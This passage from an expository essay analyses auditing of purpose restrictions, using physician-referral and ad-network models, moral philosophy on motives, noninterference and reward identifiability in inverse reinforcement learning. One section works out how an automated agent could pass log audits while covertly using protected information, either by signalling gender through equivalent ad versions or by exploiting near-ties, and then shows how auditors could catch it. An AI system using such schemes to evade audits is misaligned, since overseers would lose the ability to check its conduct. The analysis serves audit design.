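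Organisations can also run the audit in advance, on imagined logs, to work out what a rule allows. Tschantz and colleagues consider regional organisations that pool patients' medical records and let physicians read them only for treatment. In their model, a physician with spare time can read one patient's record, which improves only that patient's treatment, or study medicine, which improves everyone's. They suggest that an organisation could turn the audit's results into a simple procedure, which might, for example, let a physician read the record of someone who is not currently her patient only if she is very likely to see that person in future.

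An example with invented numbers shows how such a procedure could be derived. Suppose reading a record improves that patient's treatment by 10, studying improves any patient's treatment by 1, and only the next patient matters. If the physician is sure to see someone next, the expected benefit of reading a particular record is 10 times the chance that its patient is next, so reading is better than studying when that chance is above 10%. Audit would flag the reading if the chance were below 10%. Above 10%, it would pass the reading even if the physician was looking for gossip about a neighbour who happened to have an appointment.

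### The physician who refers patients to his own practice

Tschantz and colleagues' main example of an "only for" rule is the physician who sends X-rays to a practice he owns. In the 2012 paper, the auditor examines two logs. In both, the physician takes an X-ray, sends the record to his practice, makes a diagnosis and then stops. The logs differ only in what the X-ray showed.

In the first log, the X-ray was clear enough for a diagnosis. Diagnosing immediately is worth 12 for treatment, and sending the record first would reduce that value by delaying the diagnosis. The paper gives no discount factor for this example, but with a factor of 0.9 the delayed diagnosis would be worth 10.8. With any factor below 1, the auditor would conclude that the physician did not send the record for treatment and broke the rule.

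In the second log, the X-ray was unclear. Sending the record now scores 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.64 after discounting, while giving up scores 0. The log passes, and the audit is inconclusive.

The auditor can tell these cases apart only if the log records the state of the X-ray. If it recorded just the four actions, either situation could have produced it, and she would have to let both physicians pass. Her verdict on the first log also relies on the model's assumption that second opinions don't improve a diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues say an auditor should change this assumption if it is false. If a second opinion raised the quality of the diagnosis from 12 to 14, sending the record would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, and a physician who cared only about treatment would send it.

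Tschantz and colleagues first claimed in a 2011 paper that the physician's whole strategy is optimal for both purposes. They repeated the claim in 2012 with the same rewards for profit (9 for sending a record, 0 for everything else). The table compares the best action for each purpose, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Situation | Best for treatment | Best for profit |
|---|---|---|
| No X-ray yet | Take the X-ray | Take the X-ray |
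| X-ray is clear | Diagnose (12, against 10.8 for sending) | Send the record (9, against 0 for diagnosing) |
| X-ray is unclear | Send the record (8.64, against 0 for stopping) | Send the record (9, against 0 for stopping) |
| The practice's test has worked | Diagnose (12, against 0 for stopping) | Stop (diagnosing earns 0) |

The strategies differ at the end as well as when the X-ray is clear. Once the physician has sent the record, a diagnosis earns no further profit, so it is redundant under the non-redundancy requirement. An agent planning only for profit would stop there and leave the patient without a diagnosis.

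The second log includes the diagnosis, so the exact version of the 2012 algorithm would flag it if the auditor tested it for profit. She could then conclude that the physician was not planning for profit alone. The approximate version would let the log pass, because the diagnosis's only fault is that it is redundant. Tschantz and colleagues' example does support the weaker claim that the physician's actions fit both purposes up to the moment he sends the unclear X-ray, and that an auditor who looked at the log then could not tell which purpose he had.

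Small changes to the payments would make the original claim true. Suppose the practice earns 9 for testing an unclear X-ray and nothing for testing a clear one, perhaps because the insurer will not pay for unnecessary tests, and the physician earns 1 for each diagnosis. When the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 1 and sending the record first is worth 0.9, so he diagnoses. When it is unclear, he sends the record, and if the test works he makes the diagnosis to collect his fee. For every patient in the model, a physician planning for profit would then act as one planning for treatment would, and so would have what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

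## If the action was permitted, does it matter why it was chosen?

An auditor who can't find out why a network showed ad2 may not need to know, because the visitor sees the same ad whether the network chose it for marketing or for kickbacks. Tschantz and colleagues justify their behaviourist definition partly on the grounds that an agent's reasons don't affect its surroundings, so some auditors may not mind if it does "the right actions for the wrong reasons." They call this a more consequentialist view of compliance, one that judges conduct by its effects.

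### The case for judging only the action

This view is hard to fault in the advertising example. The kickback network served marketing as well as a compliant network would have, it did not use anyone's gender, and its choice of ad left nobody worse off. A rival advertiser might object to the kickback, but a rule against bribery could deal with that directly.

The case is even stronger when two purposes agree in every situation, as they do for a physician whose fees reward exactly the tests and diagnoses that treatment calls for. If his patient learned that he was motivated by money, she could not name a test or diagnosis that would have been different had he been motivated by her health. The behaviourist definition also sets a standard that an agent can show it has met. Under the cognitive definition, even a complete log could not clear an honest network.

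The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in ethics in *Utilitarianism*. He argued that when a motive makes no difference to an act, it makes no difference to the act's morality. He thought that 99 percent of our actions come from motives other than duty, and that they are rightly done as long as the rule of duty doesn't condemn them. On this view, someone who pulls a stranger out of a river has done the right thing even if he was hoping for a reward.

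The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with the example of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant saves the man from drowning so that he can torture him. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from a kind rescuer in intention, meaning what he wills to do, as well as in motive. The tyrant intends a far worse act, and the rescue is only its first step.

Mill's reply implies that the behaviourist case holds only if the log covers the whole act. If a doctor reads a neighbour's file and repeats the contents at dinner, she does the harm at the dinner, which the hospital's log doesn't record. The advertising example meets the condition, because both networks show ad2 and do nothing further.

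### When circumstances change

Mill also held that motives matter a great deal to our opinion of the agent, especially when they reveal a lasting disposition that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions. The kickback network has such a disposition. If the advertiser behind ad1 began to pay the most, the network would switch to ad1 at the cost of a point for marketing, while a compliant network would carry on showing ad2. (The two networks also part ways if they come to believe that their visitors are mostly women or mostly men.)

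Immanuel Kant gave a similar reason for caring about motives in his 1785 book *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, usually called the *Groundwork*. He wrote that if people do what morality requires for some other reason, their conformity to it is "only very contingent and uncertain," because that other reason will now and then lead them to act rightly but will often lead them to act wrongly.

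A behaviourist can accept all this and still say that the kickback network does nothing wrong until it shows ad1, and that Audit will flag it when it does. On this view, purpose matters only for predicting actions, and how much it matters depends on the damage an agent could do before the next audit. A badly chosen ad loses the network a point per visitor, but a physician who wants fees might perform an unnecessary operation, which no later audit can undo. The argument does not apply to the physician whose two purposes lead to the same choice for every patient, unless his fees or his patients change.

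### Rules and judgements about reasons

Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows why someone might care about reasons even when they make no difference to conduct. A shopkeeper has a duty not to overcharge an inexperienced customer. Where there is plenty of trade, a prudent shopkeeper doesn't overcharge anyone, so a child pays the same price as everyone else. Kant says that the shopkeeper serves people honestly, but that this is no reason to think he acted from duty, since his own advantage required a fixed price. Kant also finds it implausible that the shopkeeper loves his customers too much to favour one over another, so he concludes that the shopkeeper acted out of self-interest.

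The fixed price is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a dealer who cared only about honesty would charge the same. The philosopher David Velleman compares two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract customers, and the other would rather cheat them but doesn't, solely because it is forbidden. Their receipts would be identical, so we know their motives only because Velleman states them.

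Later in the book, Kant says that experience can never establish with complete certainty that someone acted purely from duty. He thinks this is true even of our own actions, since the strictest self-examination may miss a hidden impulse of self-love. An auditor who asked the dealer for his reasons might therefore get a sincere answer that was wrong.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, distinguishes how desirable an action is, which includes whether it is right or wrong, from its moral worth, which is how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant advised it. The gifts may be equally desirable, but the donors don't deserve equal praise. The shopkeeper likewise does the right thing but earns no credit for it.

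Unreliability is only part of the explanation. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit reliably produce right actions. She argues that the shopkeeper's good conduct would still seem accidental, just as someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal only happens to be reading a fine novel. The shopkeeper's reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes charging them right. On Arpaly's account, people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

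Wanting to do right isn't enough to meet this standard. Arpaly describes Ron, an extremist who wants to kill Tamara. He refrains only because she is Jewish and he believes it is wrong to kill Jews, though not people in general. He tries to do the right thing and succeeds, but his reason is morally irrelevant.

Arpaly thinks a person can deserve praise for an action without believing it is right. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft and therefore wrong. She thinks Huck deserves praise if he helps because he has come to see Jim as a person, even if he doesn't realise that he has.

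Other philosophers disagree with her about such cases. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two main camps. One holds that an action has moral worth only if the agent did it because it was right. The other, which includes Arpaly, holds that the agent must have done it because of the features that make it right. Both camps would deny credit to a shopkeeper who thinks only of profit.

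A person's reasons also affect how much blame they deserve. Arpaly points out that someone who is rude to colleagues after receiving terrible news deserves less blame than a genius who is rude because he looks down on them. A regulator might likewise fine a network less for misreading its market research than for secretly using gender.

Kant and Arpaly both accept that the shopkeeper charges the prices he should, so a behaviourist can agree with them about the action. But some rules forbid an action only when it is done for certain reasons. An employer may be free to dismiss a worker because there is nothing left for her to do, but not because she reported a safety breach. She loses the same wages either way, but the employer's reason can have its own effects once other people learn it. If her colleagues find out that she was dismissed for reporting a breach, they may keep quiet about the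 next one.

A purpose restriction is a rule about reasons, but it requires much less than moral worth. Like Kant's shopkeeper, the advertising network keeps its promise because a good public image is profitable. It still complies under the cognitive definition if it chose its strategy by planning for marketing without using gender, because the definition concerns why the network picked the ad, not why it decided to obey the rule.

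### Two versions of the same ad

The behaviourist case also assumes that an agent whose log passes has done nothing it shouldn't. Tschantz and colleagues test this assumption by changing their advertising example in two ways. The second ad now comes in two versions, ad2a and ad2b, which each score 7 with women and 7 with men. The network must also look up every visitor before showing an ad.

A compliant network still does not use the lookup's result. Because it can't avoid the lookup, the best it can achieve under simulated ignorance is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, either by showing everyone ad2a or by showing everyone ad2b.

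Now suppose the network waits until the lookup has revealed the visitor's gender, then shows ad2a to women and ad2b to men. A woman's log is [lookup finds a woman, ad2a], which the "always ad2a" strategy would also have produced. A man's log is [lookup finds a man, ad2b], which "always ad2b" would also have produced, so Audit passes both logs.

The network has nevertheless used gender, and anyone who knows the code can tell the visitor's gender from the ad. In a longer version of the paper, Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the network might be passing the information to a third party who can see which ad it picked but not the visitor's gender. If the database covers every visitor, the ad shows the visitor's gender with certainty. If it covers only 60% and the network tosses a coin for the rest, a visitor who sees ad2a is a woman with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With eight equally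 good versions, the network could signal any of eight categories, such as gender combined with one of four age bands.

Computer security has a standard term, noninterference, for the property that this network lacks. A system has noninterference if changing the protected information it receives never changes what it does. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982, and Tschantz and colleagues use a version of it for systems that involve no chance. Take any two sequences of observations, o₁ and o₂, that have the same length and differ only in protected information. The system has noninterference if, for every such pair,

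actions(o₁) = actions(o₂).

The system may react to receiving the information, as long as it reacts in the same way whatever the information turns out to be.

No single log can show a violation, because the definition compares two runs of the system. A woman's log shows that she saw ad2a, but not what the network would have done if the database had listed her as a man.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that a system has noninterference if it follows a single strategy for the merged model. The system starts with the same beliefs about every visitor, so the strategy gives the same first action. The next observation may be "woman" or "man", but the merged model groups them together, so the system forms the same new beliefs and takes the same second action. The same reasoning applies to each later step in the log. A network that complies under the cognitive definition follows such a strategy, so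 it has noninterference.

The converse is false, because a kickback network that shows everyone ad2a treats women and men alike but didn't choose its strategy by planning for marketing. The table compares four networks in the modified example, all of which look up the visitor first.

| What the network does | Meets the cognitive definition? | Does each log pass Audit? | Has noninterference? |
|---|---|---|---|
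| Plans for marketing without gender and shows everyone ad2a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows everyone ad2a because it pays the largest kickback | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows ad2a to women and ad2b to men | No | Yes | No |
| Shows everyone ad1 | No | No | Yes |

### Does the hidden use serve marketing?

Tschantz and colleagues defend their behaviourist definition against the charge that it is too weak. Sorting the two versions by gender earns the network 6.3 per visitor, the same as showing everyone ad2a. Using gender this way gains the network nothing for marketing, so it must be using gender for some other purpose. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an agent that satisfies the behaviourist definition can still use the information for another purpose, but not for the restricted one. Visitors might still object, but the network had promised only not to use gender for marketing.

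This answer works for their example but not in general. Suppose the network has no version of ad2 and must choose between ad1 and ad3, again after a compulsory lookup in a complete database. Under simulated ignorance, each ad scores 6 on average, so "always ad1" and "always ad3" are both optimal. If the network shows ad1 to women and ad3 to men, each log matches one of these strategies and therefore satisfies the behaviourist definition. But the network is using gender for marketing as profitably as it can. It scores 9 with every visitor, which is worth 8.1 after discounting, whereas a compliant network would get 5.4.

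Tschantz and colleagues overlook this possibility because their two versions of ad2 score the same with each gender, whereas ad1 and ad3 score the same only on average. Exact ties may be uncommon, but Audit can also fail to separate near-ties when it relies on approximations. If the network believed that 52% of its visitors were women, ad1 would score 6.12 and ad3 would score 5.88. A solver with bounds 0.4 above and below the true values would not separate them, so both logs would still pass.

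An auditor can expose both schemes by comparing visitors, as Tschantz and colleagues suggest. If women consistently see one ad and men another, the network is not consistently following either optimal strategy. Suppose she examines ten women and ten men, and all the women saw ad2a and all the men saw ad2b. If the network tossed a coin for each visitor, the probability of a split this complete, in either direction, would be 2/2²⁰, or about one in 524,000.

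A more careful network could make the pattern weaker. If it signalled the gender of one visitor in ten and tossed a coin for the others, 55% of women and 45% of men would see ad2a. The auditor would then need roughly 400 women and 400 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

She also has to compare women and men who visited the same page. The network may be using ad2a on its cookery pages and ad2b on its sports pages, as its policy allows, and more women than men may read about cookery. If so, the difference should disappear in this comparison. If it remains, she has good evidence that gender affected the choice of ad, but not of what the network wanted to achieve by using gender.

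### Which definition to apply

The behaviourist definition is the right one when a rule is meant to protect people from the effects of particular actions and the log records those actions through to the end. An insurer deciding whether to pay for a second X-ray needs to know whether treatment required it. If the first X-ray was unclear, the fact that the physician was thinking about his fee is no reason to refuse payment.

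When an agent deals with many people, a promise about information needs a stricter version of the same test. A regulator checking the advertising network should ask whether a single permitted strategy could have produced all its logs, not just whether each log matches some permitted strategy. This test would catch the network that shows ad1 to women and ad3 to men. The kickback network that shows everyone the same ad could still pass, which is reasonable if the regulator's job is to protect visitors from having their gender used.

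The cognitive definition is the right one when the reason is part of the offence, or when the decision is about the agent rather than one of its actions. A company that discovers an employee took a bribe to choose ad2 can discipline her, even though it would have wanted ad2 anyway. A hospital considering whether to let the physician write its referral rules should care whether he was planning for treatment or for profit. His past referrals may all have been correct, but the rules will cover patients and fees he has not yet encountered.

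## Would a longer log reveal the purpose?

An auditor who needs to know why a network chose its ads might look for the reason in a longer log. Suppose the log covers a million visitors instead of one, and all of them saw ad2.

Bayes' rule shows what the extra entries are worth. In terms of odds, it reads

odds of kickbacks after the log = odds before × P(log | kickbacks) / P(log | compliance).

When the auditor already knows that ad2's advertiser pays the most, seeing ad2 once doesn't change her suspicion, and neither does seeing it a million times. If the audience is evenly mixed, both networks were certain to show ad2 every time, so the probability of the log is 1 for each network and the odds don't change.

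Repetition is strong evidence against a different kind of rival explanation. Suppose the highest-paying advertiser changes at random from one visitor to the next, with all three advertisers equally likely. A kickback network then shows ad2 to n visitors in a row with probability (1/3)ⁿ, which is 1 in 243 for five visitors and 1 in 59,049 for ten.

In an intermediate case, one advertiser pays the most throughout, but the auditor doesn't know which. The first ad2 entry lowers her probability of kickbacks from 10% to 3.6%, as before. Later entries don't change it, because a kickback network that showed ad2 once would always show it again. The table gives the probability of kickbacks in each case, starting from 10%.

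| Visitors so far, all shown ad2 | ad2 known to pay the most | One unknown advertiser always pays the most | Best payer changes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 3.6% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.6% | 0.0002% |

A longer log therefore helps only if it includes situations in which the two purposes could have led to different ads. The compliant network and the kickback network choose different ads when they estimate that more than two-thirds of visitors are women, or fewer than one-third. Suppose the audience is evenly mixed on 99 days out of 100 and, at random, more than two-thirds female on the other. One entry from a mostly female day is enough to tell the networks apart. A 30-day log has a 26% chance of including such a day, and a 300-day log has a 95% chance. If the audience is evenly mixed every day, a longer log doesn't help.

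### An auditor who knows the whole strategy

Even a very long log shows only a sample of the network's strategy. To see whether that is the only obstacle, suppose the auditor knows what the network would do in every situation and also knows that it always plans perfectly. Theorists often make these assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. The problem is older than the name. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reports that the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour, and that economists studied similar questions in the 1970s.

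Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given strategy optimal and found very many. One of them gives every action the same reward at all times, which makes any strategy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single experiment can rule out this reward function.

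Tschantz and colleagues' rule against redundant actions excludes a constant reward. In their model, stopping always earns 0, so a constant reward has to be 0 everywhere. An agent with that reward has nothing to gain by acting and must stop at once, so a network that showed an ad must have had some purpose.

But their rule does not exclude a reward of 1 for each action the strategy prescribes and 0 for all others. This reward also fits any strategy, and it amounts to wanting to do whatever the agent did. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed strategy from its alternatives. This rule of thumb lets an algorithm pick one reward from those that fit equally well, but the choice is not evidence that the agent had that reward.

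Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best strategy unchanged. Suppose each advertiser secretly paid an employee a penny for every point in its ad's marketing score. Her kickbacks would be proportional to the marketing scores, so she would choose the same ad as an honest colleague in every situation. A theory that represents purposes as reward functions treats the two employees as having the same purpose, although their employer would consider their purposes different.

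### Moving rewards from later to sooner

Other changes to a reward function are harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied how to give a learning agent extra rewards without changing which strategy is best. Their method, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the new reward is

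R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over several steps, these extra terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the next, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁). If this continues for ever, the only term left is −Φ(s₀), so

total under R′ = total under R − Φ(s₀).

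The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount of reward from every strategy and doesn't change their ranking.

An example with two states shows how different the two reward functions can look. Suppose an ad network shows one person either a banner or a pop-up on each visit to a website. The person is either an occasional or a regular visitor. On the next visit, they are a regular if they last saw a banner and an occasional visitor if they last saw a pop-up. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential used for the shaped rewards is 0 for an occasional visitor and 10 for a regular.

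| Visitor now | Ad | Visitor next time | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | Banner | Regular | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Occasional | Pop-up | Occasional | 4 | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 |
| Regular | Banner | Regular | 10 | 10 + 9 − 10 = 9 |
| Regular | Pop-up | Occasional | 12 | 12 + 0 − 10 = 2 |

Under the original rewards, the best strategy is always to show banners. Showing banners to a regular forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. For an occasional visitor, a banner is worth 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, and a pop-up is worth 4 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. For a regular, a pop-up is worth 12 + 0.9 × 90 = 93, which is less than the 100 from banners.

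Under the shaped rewards, the same four sums give 90 for a banner and 85 for a pop-up with an occasional visitor, and 90 and 83 with a regular. Banners again lead by 5 and 7 points, but the reason for showing them has changed. A network with the original rewards gives up 4 points now to gain a regular visitor later, whereas one with the shaped rewards would choose the banner even if there were never another visit.

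A different potential changes the apparent reason again. If Φ equals the best achievable totals (90 and 100), banners earn 0, and pop-ups earn −5 with an occasional visitor and −7 with a regular. The network's purpose then appears to be just to avoid pop-ups.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to the reward that are sure to preserve the best strategy. When the environment is known, many other changes preserve it too. For example, banners would still be best if the pop-up earned an occasional visitor's network any amount below 9 instead of 4.

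Watching the network learn would not necessarily help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives extra "shaping" rewards with one that doesn't but starts with higher or lower estimates of what its actions are worth. He proved that if those starting estimates are based on the same potential as the shaping rewards, the two make the same updates throughout learning, and that for a broad class of learners their behaviour is indistinguishable. A log from the network's first day could therefore fit either extra rewards or different starting estimates.

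### What an occasional lapse gives away

A perfect planner shows banners whether they are better by 5 points or by a hundredth of a point, so its choices reveal nothing about the size of the difference. Cao and colleagues study an agent that sometimes picks a worse action, but less often the more it would lose. The probability that it takes action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

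Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the agent's strategy, V(s) is the value of being in state s, and λ sets how random the agent is. Both values include a bonus for randomness. As λ approaches 0, the agent becomes a perfect planner.

Suppose the auditor knows these probabilities exactly, along with λ, the discount factor and the way actions change the state. Cao and colleagues prove that she can still choose any value function v she likes, and that there is then exactly one reward function that fits:

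f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over every next state s′.

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The first term comes from the behaviour, and the rest from the auditor's choice of v.

A longer log would not reveal the purpose because there are more unknown rewards than independent facts about behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers free. The banner example has four rewards and two facts, so two numbers are free.

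Suppose the network shows banners to occasional visitors 80% of the time and to regulars 90% of the time, with λ = 1. The table compares the reward functions for two networks, one that values both kinds of visitor equally and one that values a regular 10 points more.

| Visitor | Ad | How often shown | Reward if both are valued equally | Reward if a regular is worth 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
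| Occasional | Banner | 80% | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Occasional | Pop-up | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Regular | Banner | 90% | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Regular | Pop-up | 10% | −2.30 | 7.70 |

(The minus signs have no meaning in themselves, since adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing.) If the network values both kinds of visitor equally, it shows banners because they give a higher immediate reward. If it values regulars more, pop-ups give an immediate reward about seven points higher, but it usually forgoes them to keep the visitor coming back. The two accounts disagree about which ad gives the higher immediate reward, yet they imply exactly the same percentages.

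Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assume equal values, so they treat the agent as if it cared only about the present. Such a method would indicate that this network likes banners, whether or not it does.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result, without weakening it, from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces, which matters for an agent with infinitely many possible belief states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that, without further assumptions, the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is."

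Assumptions about the reward can reduce the ambiguity. The lecture note gives a condition under which behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. The banner example meets this condition, so an auditor who was sure that the network's reward depended only on the kind of visitor, and not on the ad shown, could work out how much higher the reward was for a regular visitor.

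*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another kind of assumption, such as sparsity, which means that most rewards are zero. A preference for sparse rewards can miss the true ones. In the banner example, it would reject the original rewards, which contain one zero, in favor of the version in which the network only dislikes pop-ups, which contains two.

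### Behaviour in more than one setting

Behaviour depends on both an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads, which makes the reward hard to infer. To separate the two, Cao and colleagues suppose that the auditor observes two agents that share a reward function but either have different discount factors or act in environments where actions have different effects. They prove that if the settings differ in the right way, the auditor either recovers the reward up to a constant or finds that no reward function fits both agents.

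The right way means that shifting value between states can't explain both sets of behaviour at once. Formally, let w and w̃ be any two functions of the state, and let γ̃ and T̃ be the second setting's discount factor and transition probabilities. The settings are "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′),

when it holds for every state and action, forces at least one of w and w̃ to be constant.

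The banner network meets this condition if the auditor can also observe it when the discount factor is 0 and only immediate rewards matter, perhaps on the last day of its contract with the website. The auditor could then distinguish two explanations that years of ordinary logs could not separate. If the network had valued both kinds of visitor equally, it would still show banners 80% and 90% of the time. If it had valued regulars more, it would now show pop-ups on more than 99.8% of visits.

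A deadline can also reveal the purpose within a single log. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and others about agents whose reward function stays the same while their remaining time runs out. In the banner example, knowing how the network behaves on the last two visits before the contract ends would be enough, assuming it gets nothing afterwards. Its choices on the final visit show which ad it prefers when no later visit matters, and its choices on the visit before show how much it values having a regular for the final one.

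Some changes of setting don't help. If the network's ads have no effect on who visits next, changing the discount factor makes no difference to its behaviour. The auditor then can't tell whether the network gets an extra 3 points for every ad it shows to a woman, because the bonus is the same whichever ad it shows her. The bonus would affect the network's choice of ads only if the network could influence who came to the site.

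The auditor also has to estimate the probabilities from a finite log, and when two settings are nearly alike, a small error in the probabilities can become a large error in the rewards. A longer log does help here, because it makes the estimates more accurate. But the auditor must still assume that the reward function stayed the same throughout the log. If the employee who chose the ads left before the contract ended, the ads chosen on the last day reflect what somebody else wanted.

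Other results support this. Amin and Singh show that observing behavior in several suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and starting point. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that an inferred reward works in a new environment, even if they don't completely identify the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers two players who respond to each other. Observing only one fixed pair of strategies can leave it impossible to recover the exact reward, and sometimes even a reward that would lead to roughly the same responses.

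### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues this ambiguity for several kinds of evidence. For each kind, it identifies which changes to the reward function would not alter even an unlimited supply of that evidence. The table gives four of these results.

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it can't reveal |
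|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The strategy of an agent that errs less often when more is at stake | Potential shaping, and any change that keeps each action's average reward the same |
| A person's noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and changes to steps that the agent can never reach |
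| A person's noisy comparisons of any stretches of action, including single steps | Changes to impossible steps only |

Perfect behaviour is the least informative of the four. We can build a reward function that fits it by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state, then setting the rewards so that the average of R + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(s), by any amount, for every other action. In the banner example, the auditor can choose two values of Ψ and two shortfalls, which is as many quantities as there are rewards.

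Lapses help because their frequency depends on how much the network would lose by them. If a pop-up earned 8 from an occasional visitor instead of 4, its disadvantage would shrink from 5 points to 1. A perfect planner would show banners in both cases. In one of the models that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the log of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values. Under that model, the network would show banners 73% of the time instead of 99.3%. The lapses have to follow a rule like this, because if the network ignored its plan on a random tenth of visits, whatever it stood to lose, we could learn nothing about its rewards from its lapses.

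A log of actions does not contain comparisons, which require a person who can say which of two courses of action is better. Comparisons can distinguish between rewards even when no strategy can. Suppose someone who knows the network's purpose compares a single banner shown to an occasional visitor with a single pop-up. The scores are 0 and 4 under the original rewards and 9 and 4 under the shaped rewards, so her answer will usually differ between the two sets of rewards. If she can compare only complete courses of action that begin with the same visitor, shaping lowers both totals equally and her answers stay the same.

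Error-free comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones, because they show only the order in which a person ranks outcomes. A person who scores three outcomes 0, 4 and 10 would rank them the same way if the scores were 0, 4 and 6. But a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes averages 5 with the first set of scores and 3 with the second, so it beats the middle outcome only with the first set.

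These results assume that the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, and people often seem not to. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. The person values a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value.

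At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. When it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home unless she has planned for this change of mind. An auditor who assumed a constant discount rate would have to conclude that she enjoyed buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents that discount this way, behaviour may not contain enough information to identify even the strategy that is best for them.

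### When the ambiguity is harmless

Often nobody needs the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who wants to copy the banner network's strategy on the same website can use the original rewards or the shaped ones, because banners are the best choice under both. Most of the kinds of evidence that Skalse and colleagues study are enough for copying a strategy in the same setting.

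*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitating an agent, where its true preferences matter little, from understanding its motives, where those preferences are what one wants to learn. An auditor checking a purpose restriction wants to understand motives, but she rarely needs the full reward function. If she is considering only two purposes, she needs one situation in which they would lead to different actions, even if thousands of other reward functions also fit the log.

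The remaining ambiguity can become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose a change in web browsers prevents the website from recognising anyone, so that every visitor counts as occasional next time. A network with the original rewards would switch to pop-ups, which now earn 4 points while banners earn 0. A network with the shaped rewards would also switch if the 9 points were for turning an occasional visitor into a regular, since a banner no longer does that, but it would keep showing banners if the points were for showing them. Before the change, every banner produced a regular visitor, so the auditor could not have worked out from any log which of the two the points rewarded.

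Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers the network that switches. Shaping that depends on the state the agent actually reaches preserves the best strategy in every environment. If the auditor records only the average reward for each action, as Cao and colleagues do, she loses this guarantee as soon as the actions start to have different effects.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small change in an environment's probabilities can be enough. Suppose a banner turns an occasional visitor into a regular half the time. A reward of 10 when it works and −10 when it doesn't averages 0, so it leads to the same behaviour as no reward. If the success rate rises to 60%, the average becomes 2. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 also average 0 at the old rate, but they average 200 at the new one. If nothing limits how rewards may depend on outcomes, an inferred reward can imply almost anything about an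 environment whose probabilities have changed.

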